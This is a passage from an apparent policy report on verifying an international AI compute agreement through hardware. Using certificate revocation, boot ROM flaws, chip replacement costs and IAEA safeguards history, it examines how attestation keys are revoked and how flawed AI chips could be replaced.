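The web's rules now give issuers 24 hours to revoke a certificate after learning that someone has obtained its private key, or that the check of who controls the domain name was unreliable. For most other faults, they have five days. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) introduced the five-day period because the earlier rule required revocation within 24 hours for 15 problems, some of which posed no immediate threat.

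The shorter deadline was severely tested in July 2024, when the American issuer DigiCert found that it had left out a detail in checking whether some customers controlled their domain names. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the mistake affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, about 0.4% of all the certificates DigiCert had issued. It was unlikely to have helped any attacker, but the 24-hour rule still applied.

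According to DigiCert's incident report (Rowley, 2024), the company told its customers on the evening of 29 July that it would revoke their certificates in 24 hours. Alegeus Technologies, which handles healthcare accounts, went to federal court. Less than four hours before the deadline, the court issued a temporary restraining order that prohibited DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates.

The order protected one customer, but about an hour later DigiCert postponed the deadline for all of them. Operators of critical infrastructure had said they could not replace their certificates in time. DigiCert tried to separate these cases from ordinary ones, but so many customers claimed to be exceptional that its staff could not review the claims. It gave everyone who had not finished replacing their certificates until 3 August, and revoked the last web certificates that day, five days after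 the notice.

The delay occurred because some customers thought the warning email was fraudulent, others never saw it, and most replaced certificates by hand. One participant in the public discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards, which would have avoided the court case. Revoking first would also have disconnected hospitals and other services without warning.

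CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to its members, describes the arguments made in court. Alegeus said that millions of people would lose access to their accounts, that DigiCert had caused the problem and would suffer no harm from waiting, and that a seven-day delay was "no big deal". The court did not have all the contract documents, and the presentation suggests that someone needs to explain to judges how prompt revocation benefits the public. Its proposals include a standard industry response and requiring issuers to contest such orders.

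An AI agreement would face a harsher form of this problem, because a prover's government could ask its own courts to forbid a domestic chip maker to revoke a key, or order the maker not to. This is another reason for the verifier to control its own list of acceptable machines. Browser makers already have a similar power over certificate issuers. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that Google had announced a month earlier that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust, another issuer, partly because Entrust had repeatedly revoked certificates late.

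### Rehearsal and automation

Browser makers and issuers responded to the DigiCert episode mainly by requiring issuers to prepare. Since March 2025, Mozilla's policy has required issuers to write revocation deadlines into customer contracts and to test a plan for mass revocation, as Mozilla (2025) told the CA/Browser Forum. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) extended the planning requirement to all issuers and made them confirm by 1 December 2025 that they had a plan. In its 2026 drill, Let's Encrypt (2026) revoked certificates in a test system and signalled its customers' software to renew immediately, as it would in a real emergency.

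The results so far are mixed. In October 2025 the Chinese issuer SHECA followed its plan, but its report on the delay still listed 1,391 of 6,920 faulty certificates as valid (SHECA, 2025). In April 2026 SSL.com revoked 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours, according to Wayne's mailing-list post *EJBCA* (2026), though SSL.com's own *Compliance Update* (2026) gives no count. If Wayne's figure is right, SSL.com revoked about 20 times as many certificates as DigiCert in a fifth of the time.

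Automation probably explains much of the difference. SSL.com had issued all the affected certificates through ACME, a protocol that lets a server request and install certificates without human help. Organisations that still rely on people fared worse in July 2026, when the Greek issuer HARICA had to revoke nearly four months' worth of certificates. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) warned Czech universities that they would have to replace even certificates they had just renewed because of an earlier HARICA mistake. HM's *Revocation of certificates by HARICA* (2026) reports that the Munich university converted its certificate portal at short notice to get certificates from Let's Encrypt instead.

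A verifier could copy both practices. It could rehearse revoking, say, 1,000 working chips every year to find out how long the operator takes to restore them. It could also have a second issuer certify the same chips, so that the fleet would still have credentials if one maker's signing system failed.

### Estonia's identity cards

Website owners can generate a new key on any computer, but replacing a key inside a chip is harder. In 2017, Estonia had to do this for more than half of its population. Estonians use their identity cards to sign contracts, see medical records and vote online. Each card's chip generates its own secret keys, but a flaw called ROCA in software from the German chip maker Infineon made some of these keys much weaker than they should have been.

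The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017. Estonia's Information System Authority learned of it on 30 August, almost seven months later. It announced the flaw on 5 September and took its public directory of card keys offline, which made an attack harder. The flaw affected about 760,000 cards, some almost three years old.

Sending out that many new cards would have taken a long time, but the chips also supported a second signature method, based on elliptic curves, that the flaw did not affect. Engineers wrote software that made a card generate a new key of this kind and then loaded a matching certificate. From late October, people could update their cards at home with an ordinary card reader or at a police office. Demand was so heavy that the authorities at first gave priority to doctors and others who needed the card for work.

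Estonia suspended the old certificates on the night of 3 November, 65 days after the authority had learned of the flaw. Cards without the update could no longer sign electronically, although they remained valid as physical identity documents. Their holders had until the end of March 2018 to renew the certificates remotely, and nearly 500,000 cards received new ones in that time. Estonia then revoked the certificates that had not been renewed.

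Estonia's suspension of the vulnerable cards' certificates ended the danger 148 days before the repair programme finished. The cards had been vulnerable for about three years by then, although Estonia knew of no forged signatures. A verifier can do the same by refusing weak keys as soon as most of the fleet can operate without them, which leaves slow operators to face the consequences of their own delay.

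The card could be repaired remotely because it had a spare signature method, built in years before anyone needed it, and because the issuer could recognise a genuine card without relying on the weak key. Without that second feature, anyone who had worked out the key could have requested the new certificate. An AI chip should probably have both features. However, Estonian cardholders wanted the repair, whereas a prover that had already copied its chips' keys would have little reason to replace them quickly.

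### Microsoft's staged revocations

Some revocations have to reach the device itself, so that it stops running software it used to accept. In Secure Boot on personal computers, for example, the firmware checks signatures and also keeps a list of programs it must block even though they are signed.

In January 2022 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the program that starts Windows but did not add the old versions to the list of revoked software. Their signatures were still valid, so an attacker could use them against a fully updated computer. By March 2023 security researchers had confirmed that criminals were selling malicious software that did this. That May, Microsoft released a fix for a related flaw and included a way to revoke the old versions, but left it switched off.

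It had good reason to hesitate, because installation discs, recovery drives, backups and the servers that start office computers over a network all contained old versions of the program. A computer with the new list would not start from any of them, and reinstalling Windows would not undo the change. Some computers also had faulty firmware that might not handle the update correctly. A company that applied the revocation too early could therefore find that none of its recovery drives worked when it needed them.

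Microsoft divided the change into stages. Administrators could first turn it on manually and test it, then update their recovery media, and Microsoft would enforce it for everyone later. Microsoft originally planned enforcement for the first quarter of 2024, but later said it would not begin before January 2026, more than two and a half years after the fix, and promised at least six months' notice.

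In the later stages, Microsoft also moves computers to a signing certificate from 2023 and then revokes its predecessor from 2011. This blocks all the old versions with one entry in the firmware's revocation list. Listing each old program separately would use up the small amount of memory that the firmware sets aside for the list. The revocation is needed even though the 2011 certificate expired in October 2026, because the firmware ignores the expiry date and computers generally continue to accept the programs the certificate signed.

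A treaty verifier would deal with fewer kinds of machine and could set a firmer deadline once operators had working recovery media. It would also need proof that the prover had installed the new revocation list. Many computers have a separate security chip that records a fingerprint of the list each time the computer starts, so the verifier could ask for that fingerprint in the attestation.

### Android's attestation keys

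Google's experience with Android phones is closer to the problem of an untrustworthy owner. An Android phone can sign an attestation that its software is genuine. Banks and other app developers use this attestation to decide whether to trust the phone. Some owners who have modified their phones want to pass this check, and they can do so with an attestation key copied from another device.

Phone makers used to install attestation keys at the factory. Google had them put the same key in every phone in a batch of at least 100,000, so that nobody could use the key to track an individual. A single leaked key let any number of modified phones pass as phones from that batch. Google has added many leaked keys to its public list of revoked keys. But revoking a shared key also invalidates the attestations of every unmodified phone that has it, and the owners of those phones may not know why an app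 has stopped working.

Google has since replaced this arrangement. Newer phones generate their own key pair. The private key never leaves the device, and the factory records only the public key. The phone later creates attestation keys and requests short-lived certificates for them from Google's server. Google made this optional in Android 12 and compulsory for phones that launched with Android 13. Different apps see different keys, which protects privacy without making thousands of phones share one.

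If Google learns that someone has broken into one of these phones, it can stop renewing that phone's certificates, and the existing ones soon expire. App developers don't have to download anything. A thief who has copied only an attestation key can't use it after its certificate expires, but one who has copied the phone's underlying secret can keep requesting new certificates until Google notices.

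### When revocation works

These cases suggest three conditions for effective revocation. First, each device should have its own key. Revoking a shared key also penalizes honest operators who use it, so the verifier will be tempted to delay. Phone makers shared keys across devices to protect their customers' privacy, but an AI agreement has less need for shared keys because the parties would already have declared the chips.

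Somebody also has to notice the leak, and this may be the hardest condition for a treaty to meet. Google can often find leaked Android keys easily because people share them online. A government that copied keys from its own chips would keep the copying secret. It might run prohibited work on those chips while another computer signed their daily attestations. The verifier could look for a key being used in two places, or for attestations that did not match the site's power use. Inspectors could also visit randomly chosen chips and check what they were running. If 2,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 were cheating, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

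Finally, copying another key has to cost the prover more than revoking it costs the verifier. Otherwise, the prover can replace its stolen keys faster than the verifier can withdraw them. The attacks of 2025 made this condition harder to meet, because they extracted keys cheaply even from fully patched servers. Exploiting ROCA was more expensive. The researchers estimated that working out one key of the length used on Estonia's cards would cost roughly $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing, so an attacker could have afforded to target a few valuable keys but not the whole population's.

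Suppose that the prover in the running example of 100,000 chips wants to use 2,000 of them for a prohibited training run. That is around the lower end of what Baker and colleagues count as large-scale computing. It needs a copied key for each chip, and its technicians can copy 50 a day. Once old keys are being lost as fast as new ones arrive, the number in use is:

copied keys in use = keys copied per day × days each copy lasts

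To have 2,000 in use at once, the prover needs each copy to last at least 40 days. Whether it does depends on how the parties manage the keys:

| How the parties manage keys | Days a copy lasts | Most copies in use at once |
|---|---|---|
| All chips share one key | Until someone notices | One copy serves all 100,000 chips |
| Individual keys, replaced every 200 days; nobody notices the leaks | Up to 200 | 10,000 |
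| Individual keys; verifier notices each leak after 55 days and revokes the key in 5 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Individual keys; verifier notices each leak after 25 days and revokes the key in 5 | 30 | 1,500 |
| Individual keys, replaced every 7 days; nobody notices the leaks | Up to 7 | 350 |

Only the last two arrangements keep the prover below 2,000. Cutting the revocation deadline from five days to one would hardly matter in the third case, where a copy would still last 56 days and the prover could have 2,800 copies in use. Weekly replacement works better here than either kind of revocation because it does not depend on detection.

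The figure of 350 assumes that the technicians cannot copy keys any faster and that a copied key reveals nothing about its successor. If they could copy 500 keys a day, they would have up to 3,500 in use even with weekly replacement. If they copied the chip's root secret instead of its current key, the copy would keep working until the verifier found out.

The verifier can also raise the prover's cost of being caught copying a key. Suppose the prover spends $200 in labour to copy a key, and the verifier spends $1,000 to confirm a leak and issue a new key. The prover could then exhaust the verifier's budget cheaply. But if the agreement withdrew the chip along with its key, and a replacement chip cost $30,000, each copy the verifier discovered would cost the prover 30 times as much as it cost the verifier. An honest operator could also lose the use of its chips if a third party stole its keys,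 so the agreement would need a quick appeals process, perhaps including an inspection of the chip.

Withdrawing chips one at a time is reasonable while leaks are rare. But if a design flaw made it easy to copy the root secret of any chip of a given model, the verifier would have to treat every key of that model as suspect. Revoking them all would take a few minutes, but would leave the owner with 100,000 chips whose signatures the verifier no longer accepted. New certificates would not help, because the root secrets could still be copied.

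## Replacing chips whose flaws cannot be patched

If anyone can copy the root secrets of a fleet of chips, the fleet needs new chips or a way to manage without trusting the old ones. Most flaws in the silicon itself require the same. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, the security features built into AI chips will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture.

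Phones and game consoles provide the best record of what happens after an unpatchable chip flaw is discovered, because their makers sold millions of flawed chips and hobbyists documented the results.

### Why nobody can rewrite a boot ROM

A boot ROM holds its code in the physical structure of the chip. The factory sets each bit by making or omitting a tiny connection, so changing a bit would mean rebuilding that part of the chip.

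Manufacturers make boot code permanent for security. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that an iPhone runs its boot ROM without verifying it first, and that the chain of signature checks begins there. If software could rewrite the boot ROM, an intruder could too, and the later checks would be worthless. The same protection prevents the manufacturer from fixing flaws in the boot ROM.

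Some chips include a small memory that the factory can write once, and the boot ROM reads corrections from it at start-up. After the maker seals the chip, nobody can add more corrections. A designer could leave this memory open for later repairs, but anyone who could write to it would control the code that every other check depends on.

### Two flaws in Apple's boot ROMs

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit that used a boot ROM flaw to let someone with physical access to an Apple device run their own code as it started. In June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, which did the same on the next two generations of iPhone chip through a different flaw. According to TechSpot, the two exploits together affect every iPhone from the 4S to the 11.

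| | checkm8 | usbliter8 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of publication | 27 September 2019 | 18 June 2026 |
| Main chips affected | A5 to A11 | A12 and A13 |
| iPhones affected | 4S to X | XS to 11, and the second-generation SE |
| Other products affected | Some iPads, Apple Watches, iPod Touches and Apple TVs | Some iPads and Apple Watches, and the HomePod mini |
| First affected iPhone went on sale | October 2011 | September 2018 |
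| First iPhone with a newer, unaffected chip | September 2018 | October 2020 |

Both flaws existed for nearly eight years before the public learned of them. TechSpot mentions a similar, recently revealed flaw in Microsoft's Xbox One, a console first sold in 2013.

Apple had unaffected chips on sale before either flaw became public, so it did not have to design a correction. But the newer chips did not protect people who already owned affected devices. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, knew of no practical fix for checkm8 and said that only replacing the device guaranteed immunity. Gangwar (2026), in *Your aging iPhone might be vulnerable to a flaw Apple can't patch*, reached the same conclusion about usbliter8.

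Apple also kept selling some vulnerable models after checkm8 appeared. It sold the iPhone 8 until April 2020, the last iPod Touch until May 2022 and the Apple TV HD until October 2022. This was defensible for a company whose customers mostly fear thieves and remote attackers, but a verifier would have seen the number of untrustworthy devices grow for three years after the flaw became public.

By the time usbliter8 appeared, Apple had stopped selling iPhones and iPads with the affected chips, but many were still in use. TechSpot reports that the iPhone 11, introduced in 2019, will receive the 2026 version of Apple's operating system, which guarantees it at least another year of updates.

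9to5Mac reports that the researchers, Paradigm Shift, thanked Apple for a prompt and constructive response, and MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) says the two coordinated the disclosure. But Paganini (2026), in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*, found no CVE number or Apple security advisory as of the day after publication. A verifier that relied on official advisories would have missed the exploit, at least at first.

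### What can be done without replacing the chip

A partial remedy is to rely on checks that do not depend on the flawed code. An iPhone's Secure Enclave is a separate part of the chip that guards the owner's data and checks its own software at start-up. Schneier (2019) reported in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* that checkm8 did not get past the enclave, so a thief without the passcode would still have trouble reading the phone. Paradigm Shift said that usbliter8 did not directly compromise the enclave either, but warned that control of the boot ROM might open new ways to attack it.

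This helps a verifier less than it helps a phone's owner, because the owner wants to keep data from a stranger, while the verifier wants to know what the main processor is running. If false software can start on the main processor, it might pass a false fingerprint to an intact enclave, which would sign that fingerprint with a genuine key. A later check is useful to the verifier only if a separate component measures the software directly.

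The maker can also release software that disables features, which leaves the flaw in place but limits what exploiting it gives access to. In 2020, Apple's iOS 14 stopped the Secure Enclave on some models affected by checkm8 from unlocking the owner's data if the phone had started from a recovery mode. People who wanted to modify an iPhone X then had to do without a passcode.

Physical custody is more effective, because exploiting either flaw requires having the device and connecting a cable to it. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* that this limits widespread abuse but increases the risk for seized, stolen or unattended devices. As with the attacks of 2025, the prover's own locks and guards do not help the verifier. Tamper-evident seals over the relevant connectors might help if inspectors checked them often and the flaw could be reached only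 through those connectors.

Schneier also reported that restarting a phone removed any changes made with checkm8. TechSpot says that firmware altered with usbliter8 survives a restart, which would make the changes harder to remove. The difference matters to someone who gets a stolen phone back, but not much to a verifier, because a prover could rerun checkm8 after every restart.

The last option is to withdraw the devices from sensitive work. Paganini advises organisations to list every affected device in a sensitive role, speed up its replacement and treat custody as a security control. The interim restrictions described earlier, such as small clusters and work that the verifier can rerun, would serve the same purpose for AI chips. But restrictions designed for a 90-day rollout might have to last for years, and operators would press increasingly hard to relax them.

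### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo corrected a flaw in newer Switch consoles but left the old ones in use. Researchers disclosed the flaw, in the boot ROM of the console's Nvidia chip, in April 2018. It let owners run software that Nintendo had not approved. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles by the end of March.

The chip had a write-once memory for factory corrections, so Nvidia and Nintendo could fix the flaw in new consoles without redesigning the chip. By July, about three months after the disclosure, buyers were finding new consoles without the flaw. These looked the same as the old ones, and shops sold both. A revised chip followed in 2019.

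Nintendo could not fix the flaw in consoles it had already sold. It could ban a modified console from its online services when it detected one, but the owner could keep using it offline. By March 2025, Nintendo had sold about 152 million Switches, roughly 20 million of them before July 2018. Sales of corrected consoles had reduced the flawed share to about an eighth, or slightly more if shops were slow to clear old stock.

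Those old consoles also became more desirable to some buyers. Hobbyists compiled lists of serial numbers to help people who wanted to modify a console find a flawed one second-hand. A state that wanted to cheat would have the same reason to keep its oldest AI chips, or to buy other people's. Replacement therefore has to include destroying the old chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors could extend this by watching flawed chips being destroyed.

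### How long it takes to correct silicon

When the factory cannot correct a chip with write-once memory, the maker has to change the silicon. Engineers alter the design and simulate it to check that the change works and breaks nothing else. A specialist then produces new masks, the patterned plates that a factory uses to print each layer. The factory builds the layers one after another on a silicon wafer, and another plant joins the finished chips to their memory, tests them and packs them for shipping.

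The time required depends on what has to change. Engineers can often confine new boot ROM code to a few wiring layers, so the factory can finish wafers it had set aside partly built. A flaw in the security circuits, such as the weak memory encryption behind the attacks of 2025, may require a new design and a full set of masks. Fabrication alone takes three to five months, at a day to a day and a half for each of up to 100 layers. The figures in this table are rough estimates for an advanced chip, not any maker's schedule.

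| Step | New boot ROM code (months) | Redesigned security circuits (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Change and check the design | 1–2 | 6–12 |
| Make the masks | 1 | 1–2 |
| Fabricate the wafers | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| Package and test the chips | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| Total before shipping | 4–8 | 12–22 |

Two real cases fit these ranges. In August 2024, Nvidia said it had changed a mask for Blackwell, its new AI chip, and expected to increase production in the quarter beginning in late October. The change was meant to improve yield, the proportion of chips that work, not security. The case shows how quickly a chipmaker can make a fix when the change is limited, commercial pressure is intense and no customers have chips to replace. Nvidia did not say in its announcement when its engineers first noticed the problem, so the whole process may have taken longer.

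Intel took longer to correct Meltdown, a flaw that let programs read protected memory. Google researchers reported it in June 2017, and the first Intel desktop processors with a hardware fix went on sale 16 months later, in October 2018. Software updates protected customers in the meantime, but they would not be able to do so if the flaw were in the boot ROM.

Rival states would also have to check that the corrected chip had no new backdoor. A specialist whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that changing the masks of an existing chip normally requires several levels of approval, leaves a paper trail and becomes known to many people in the company. Reviewers could examine those records and interview staff while the factory was making the wafers, then take the first finished chips apart during packaging. Because this work would overlap with production, the review need not add its full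 length to the schedule.

The maker could send the first corrected chips to the verifier, for the computers it uses to rerun declared work. Baker and colleagues point out that a small batch for this purpose would cost much less than replacing all of the prover's chips. The verifier could then trust its own calculations again long before it could trust the prover's chips.

### What replacement would cost

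To illustrate the cost, Baker and colleagues imagine replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each, for a total of $120 billion. They chose 4 million because one study estimated that Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre processors in 2023. That figure also matches a later Nvidia disclosure cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells.

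Replacement could now cost more. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips in August 2026. Replacing them all at $30,000 each would cost $600 billion, although many are cheaper than an H100.

A flaw would probably not affect every AI chip, but one product line can make up much of the total. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's figures, attributes about half of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold by mid-2026 to Nvidia's Blackwell and its upgraded version. Makers may also reuse flawed boot ROM code in later chips. The checkm8 flaw, for example, persisted through seven generations of Apple's main phone chip.

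The purchase price overstates the loss in one respect, because operators would eventually have replaced the old chips anyway. If a $30,000 chip normally lasts five years, an owner who scraps it after two loses about $18,000 of its value, or $72 billion across 4 million chips. But none of these figures includes labour or the income lost while servers are out of action.

Manufacturing capacity may also limit replacement more than money does. Factories already sell most of the advanced chips they can make, so a replacement chip usually leaves one fewer for other buyers.

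### Waiting for new chips to outnumber old ones

The parties might hope to avoid this expense by waiting for newer chips to far outnumber the flawed ones, as newer consoles did with the Switch. The world's stock of AI computing power is growing so quickly that any group of chips soon becomes a small part of it.

Suppose that every chip in use is flawed on the day the parties decide to correct the design, and that the maker goes on selling flawed chips until corrected ones are ready *L* months later. After that, all new chips are sound. If nobody removes any old chips and the total stock doubles every *D* months, then from month *L* onwards the flawed share of computing power at month *t* is:

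flawed share = 2^(−(*t* − *L*)/*D*)

With *L* = 12 and *D* = 10, the share stays at 100% for a year, then falls to 50% by month 22 and 10% by about month 45.

The ten-month doubling time corresponds to an older Epoch AI estimate for Nvidia's chips. More recent figures show somewhat faster growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, a doubling time of about 8.7 months. According to the Russian report, this covers all chips sold to date, as the formula requires. In October, Epoch AI had reported a doubling time of nine months for the capacity sold each quarter. If growth is steady, the total stock grows at the same rate as quarterly sales, so the two figures agree well.

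| What Epoch AI measured | Growth per year | Doubling time in months | Flawed share reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity of Nvidia's chips since 2019 | 2.3 times | 10.0 | Month 45 |
| Total capacity of all major designers' chips since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7.0 | Month 35 |
| New capacity sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9.1 | Month 42 |
| Total capacity of chips sold, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 8.7 | Month 41 |

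With the latest estimate, the flawed share therefore falls to 10% only about four months sooner. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, although they are not statistically significant. If the stock doubled only once a year, the flawed share would not fall to 10% until month 52. An agreement that limited AI chip production would also slow dilution, so the parties could not rely on dilution if they wanted to slow the growth of computing power as well.

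These estimates measure computing power. The number of chips is probably growing more slowly, because each generation is faster. For example, Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips by its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. An inspector counting chips would therefore find that flawed ones remained a large share for longer than the table suggests.

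Old chips lose importance faster for some purposes. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the same year, because newer chips handle that work much better. At that rate, the flawed chips' share of this capacity would fall to 10% at about month 30. The right measure depends on what the agreement prohibits.

### Why a falling share is not a repair

A more serious weakness of the formula is that the amount of flawed computing power never falls, and even grows until the corrected chips arrive. If the running example's fleet of 100,000 chips grows 2.6 times in the first year, the prover will have the equivalent of 260,000 flawed chips by month 12. At month 41, when these make up only 10% of the fleet, the prover will still have all of them.

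A prohibited training run might need about 2,000 chips, so the prover would have enough flawed chips for 130 such runs at once. Dilution reduces the advantage a cheat could gain over rivals with much larger fleets of sound chips, but it does not stop the cheat from building something dangerous. Baker and colleagues note that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls over time. The old chips could therefore become more useful for some violations even as they became a smaller share of the total.

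The parties can reduce flawed capacity by ending the installation of flawed chips and by replacing old ones with corrected chips. The table compares the results if corrected chips arrive at month 12 and supply then follows the same growth path as before. It measures capacity in original-chip equivalents and ignores installation time.

| Policy | Flawed capacity at month 12 | Last flawed chips removed |
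|---|---|---|
| Keep installing flawed chips; remove none | 260,000 | Never |
| Stop installing flawed chips; remove none | 100,000 | Never |
| Keep installing; half of the corrected chips replace old ones | 260,000 | Month 26 |
| Keep installing; all of the corrected chips replace old ones | 260,000 | Month 21 |
| Stop installing; all of the corrected chips replace old ones | 100,000 | Month 16 |

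When total computing capacity doubles every 8.7 months, chipmakers produce as much new capacity in that time as existed at the start. They could therefore replace the whole fleet in 8.7 months if they used all new production for replacements.

In the boot ROM version of the earlier example, replacing the chips took three years and the blind period was 1,395 days. If the parties instead used every corrected chip to replace a flawed one, the problem would go unnoticed for 210 days, deciding what to do would take 30, correcting the chip 365, and replacing the fleet about 265. The total would be 870 days, still more than two years, and the operator's computing capacity would not grow during the last nine months.

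Stopping the installation of flawed chips saves nearly five more months, but the operator loses a year of growth while it waits. Neither side would accept that loss unless the other did too. If the flaw affected only one country's chips, that country would fall behind its rival by complying, and might prefer to leave the agreement.

### Replacing a small device instead

Replacement would be much easier if the verification equipment were separate from the AI chip. Baker and colleagues argue that a conflict arises when one chip both does the work and verifies it, because improving its security might delay the whole chip, reduce its performance or require a different supplier. A separate device can have a simple design and a supplier that the verifier trusts, and operators can attach it to chips they already own.

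Replacing only the security hardware is also cheaper than replacing whole chips. In one of the flexHEG examples, security hardware costs about 5% as much as the AI chip. For a $30,000 chip, that is $1,500. Replacing the security hardware for 4 million chips would cost $6 billion, compared with $120 billion for the chips themselves. Operators would also keep their computing power, so AI chip makers would not have to divert production from other customers.

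A small device should also take less time to correct. Manufacturers could make it with an older process that needs perhaps 30 or 40 layers, which would cut fabrication to one or two months. They could also put some functions on reprogrammable chips, whose circuits engineers can change without making new silicon, but this would again raise the problem of who may approve a change.

Separate devices can also be insecure. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who defeated an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high certification. An agreement should therefore assume that the devices will eventually need replacing and plan for it. The parties could design two devices that share no code or circuits, install one, and store enough of the other under joint guard. If the first failed, replacing it would take only as long as installing the second.

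Suppose the 100,000 chips were in servers of eight, with one device per server, and ten crews could each replace 20 devices a day. They would replace all 12,500 devices in about 63 days. If the flaw went unnoticed for 210 days and deciding what to do took another 30, the blind period would be 303 days, about a third of the 870 days needed to replace the AI chips. Inspectors would have to be present to guard against tampering while the servers were open and to collect the old devices.

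The device has to be easy to remove, which conflicts with some ways of protecting it. Replacing flexHEG's guarantee processor, for example, would mean breaking the tamper-proof enclosure it shares with the AI chip, and probably issuing new keys to the chip. A sealed module in its own socket would be easier to replace, but somebody might interfere with its connection to the chip.

A removable device can also measure less of what the chip is doing. The fastest links between AI chips are proprietary, and makers package the memory together with the processor, so tapping either connection would require redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the system. Links between servers are easier to tap but carry at most about a tenth as much data. Baker and colleagues say that measurements precise enough to leave little room for error might require one device per chip, which would mean making and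 installing millions. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Baker and colleagues therefore think external devices are most suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing would not be a major concern. They expect this to be more likely in the early years of an agreement than later, because AI systems will come to need less computing power. The parties could use the early years to develop AI chips with better security, but those chips would also have boot ROMs.

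## Establishing what happened while the check was not working

Repairing a check restores trust in new evidence but does not show what happened while it was not working. In the last example, the check did not work for 303 days, long enough for a prover to have trained a prohibited model.

Nuclear inspectors have faced similar gaps. They reconstructed most of what they needed in South Africa, where the government helped them, but have reconstructed very little in Iran, where they have had little help.

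### Continuity of knowledge

The IAEA's inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors rely on earlier measurements as long as seals, cameras and regular visits show that nobody has disturbed the material. They call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. According to Al-Monitor (2026), inspectors lose track of the material if they go too long without oversight. An earlier measurement then shows only what was there when it was taken.

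Inspectors first measure the stock again, which gives them a new baseline for future checks. To tell whether anything is missing, they also need to know how much there should be, so they examine operating records and interview the people who ran the plant. Finally, they state what they can no longer establish.

At a plant that enriches uranium, inspectors can test the records by tracking uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The plant concentrates uranium-235 in one stream and leaves depleted uranium in another. It creates no new uranium-235, so over the plant's lifetime:

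uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in enriched product + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + known losses + amount unaccounted for

If the last amount is larger than measurement errors can explain, either the records are wrong or the state has not declared everything. Even small measurement errors matter. If a plant has produced 100 tonnes of depleted uranium and its staff misjudged the uranium-235 content by 0.025 percentage points, the balance will be off by 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount that the IAEA assumes is enough for one nuclear weapon.

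### South Africa, 1991 to 1994

South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, and the government declared its nuclear material six weeks later. Inspectors had no earlier measurements of their own from the country's two enrichment plants. To check whether the declaration was complete, they had to reconstruct more than fifteen years of production.

According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the South African authorities first offered only the older plant's operating records, which the inspectors considered insufficient. The authorities then added accounts for both plants, details of imports, and the older plant's electricity consumption since 1980. They withheld shipping documents to protect their suppliers' identities. Fortunately, many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require states to keep records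 for only five years.

The inspectors checked a random selection of the records for consistency and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. They also analysed samples of uranium and visited every site they asked to see. In September 1992, they reported apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 balances of both plants. The discrepancies probably arose because managers had kept careful accounts of the valuable enriched uranium but not of the depleted uranium, which was worth little. The IAEA said it had found "no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete.

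Six months later, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. This was consistent with the inventory, because workers had melted down the weapons' uranium and returned it to the atomic energy corporation before the agreement took effect. But the inspectors had not discovered the weapons programme. In 1992 they had visited a site in the Kalahari desert where South Africa had dug two test shafts in the 1970s before abandoning the site. They saw a metal building with a concrete floor and found no evidence of nuclear testing. Whether inspectors find evidence depends heavily on whether they know what to look for.

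The IAEA then investigated the weapons programme as well. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) describes how inspectors audited the transfers of weapons-grade uranium, interviewed the main staff, and compared the numbers on leftover components with the weapons' logbooks. But officials had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by the day before the announcement, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices.

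The inspectors also returned to the older enrichment plant's records. They studied thousands of documents, including technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant, and reduced the discrepancy to a level that normal uncertainty could explain. They separately calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and the result was consistent with the declaration.

In September 1993, after 22 inspection missions, the IAEA said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the older plant's figures were consistent. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Heinonen, 2014) reports that the agency had given lower priority to the newer plant, which made only low-enriched uranium, and was still working on that plant's figures. South African History Online dates the IAEA's confirmation that the weapons had been dismantled to 19 August 1994. Even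 with a cooperative government and unusually complete records, inspectors took two years to answer the most important question, about the older plant, and almost three to confirm the dismantlement.

### Iran, 2021 to 2026

The gap in Iran has resulted mostly from open refusal and war, so it is not a verification break, but inspectors would also have to reconstruct what happened during it.

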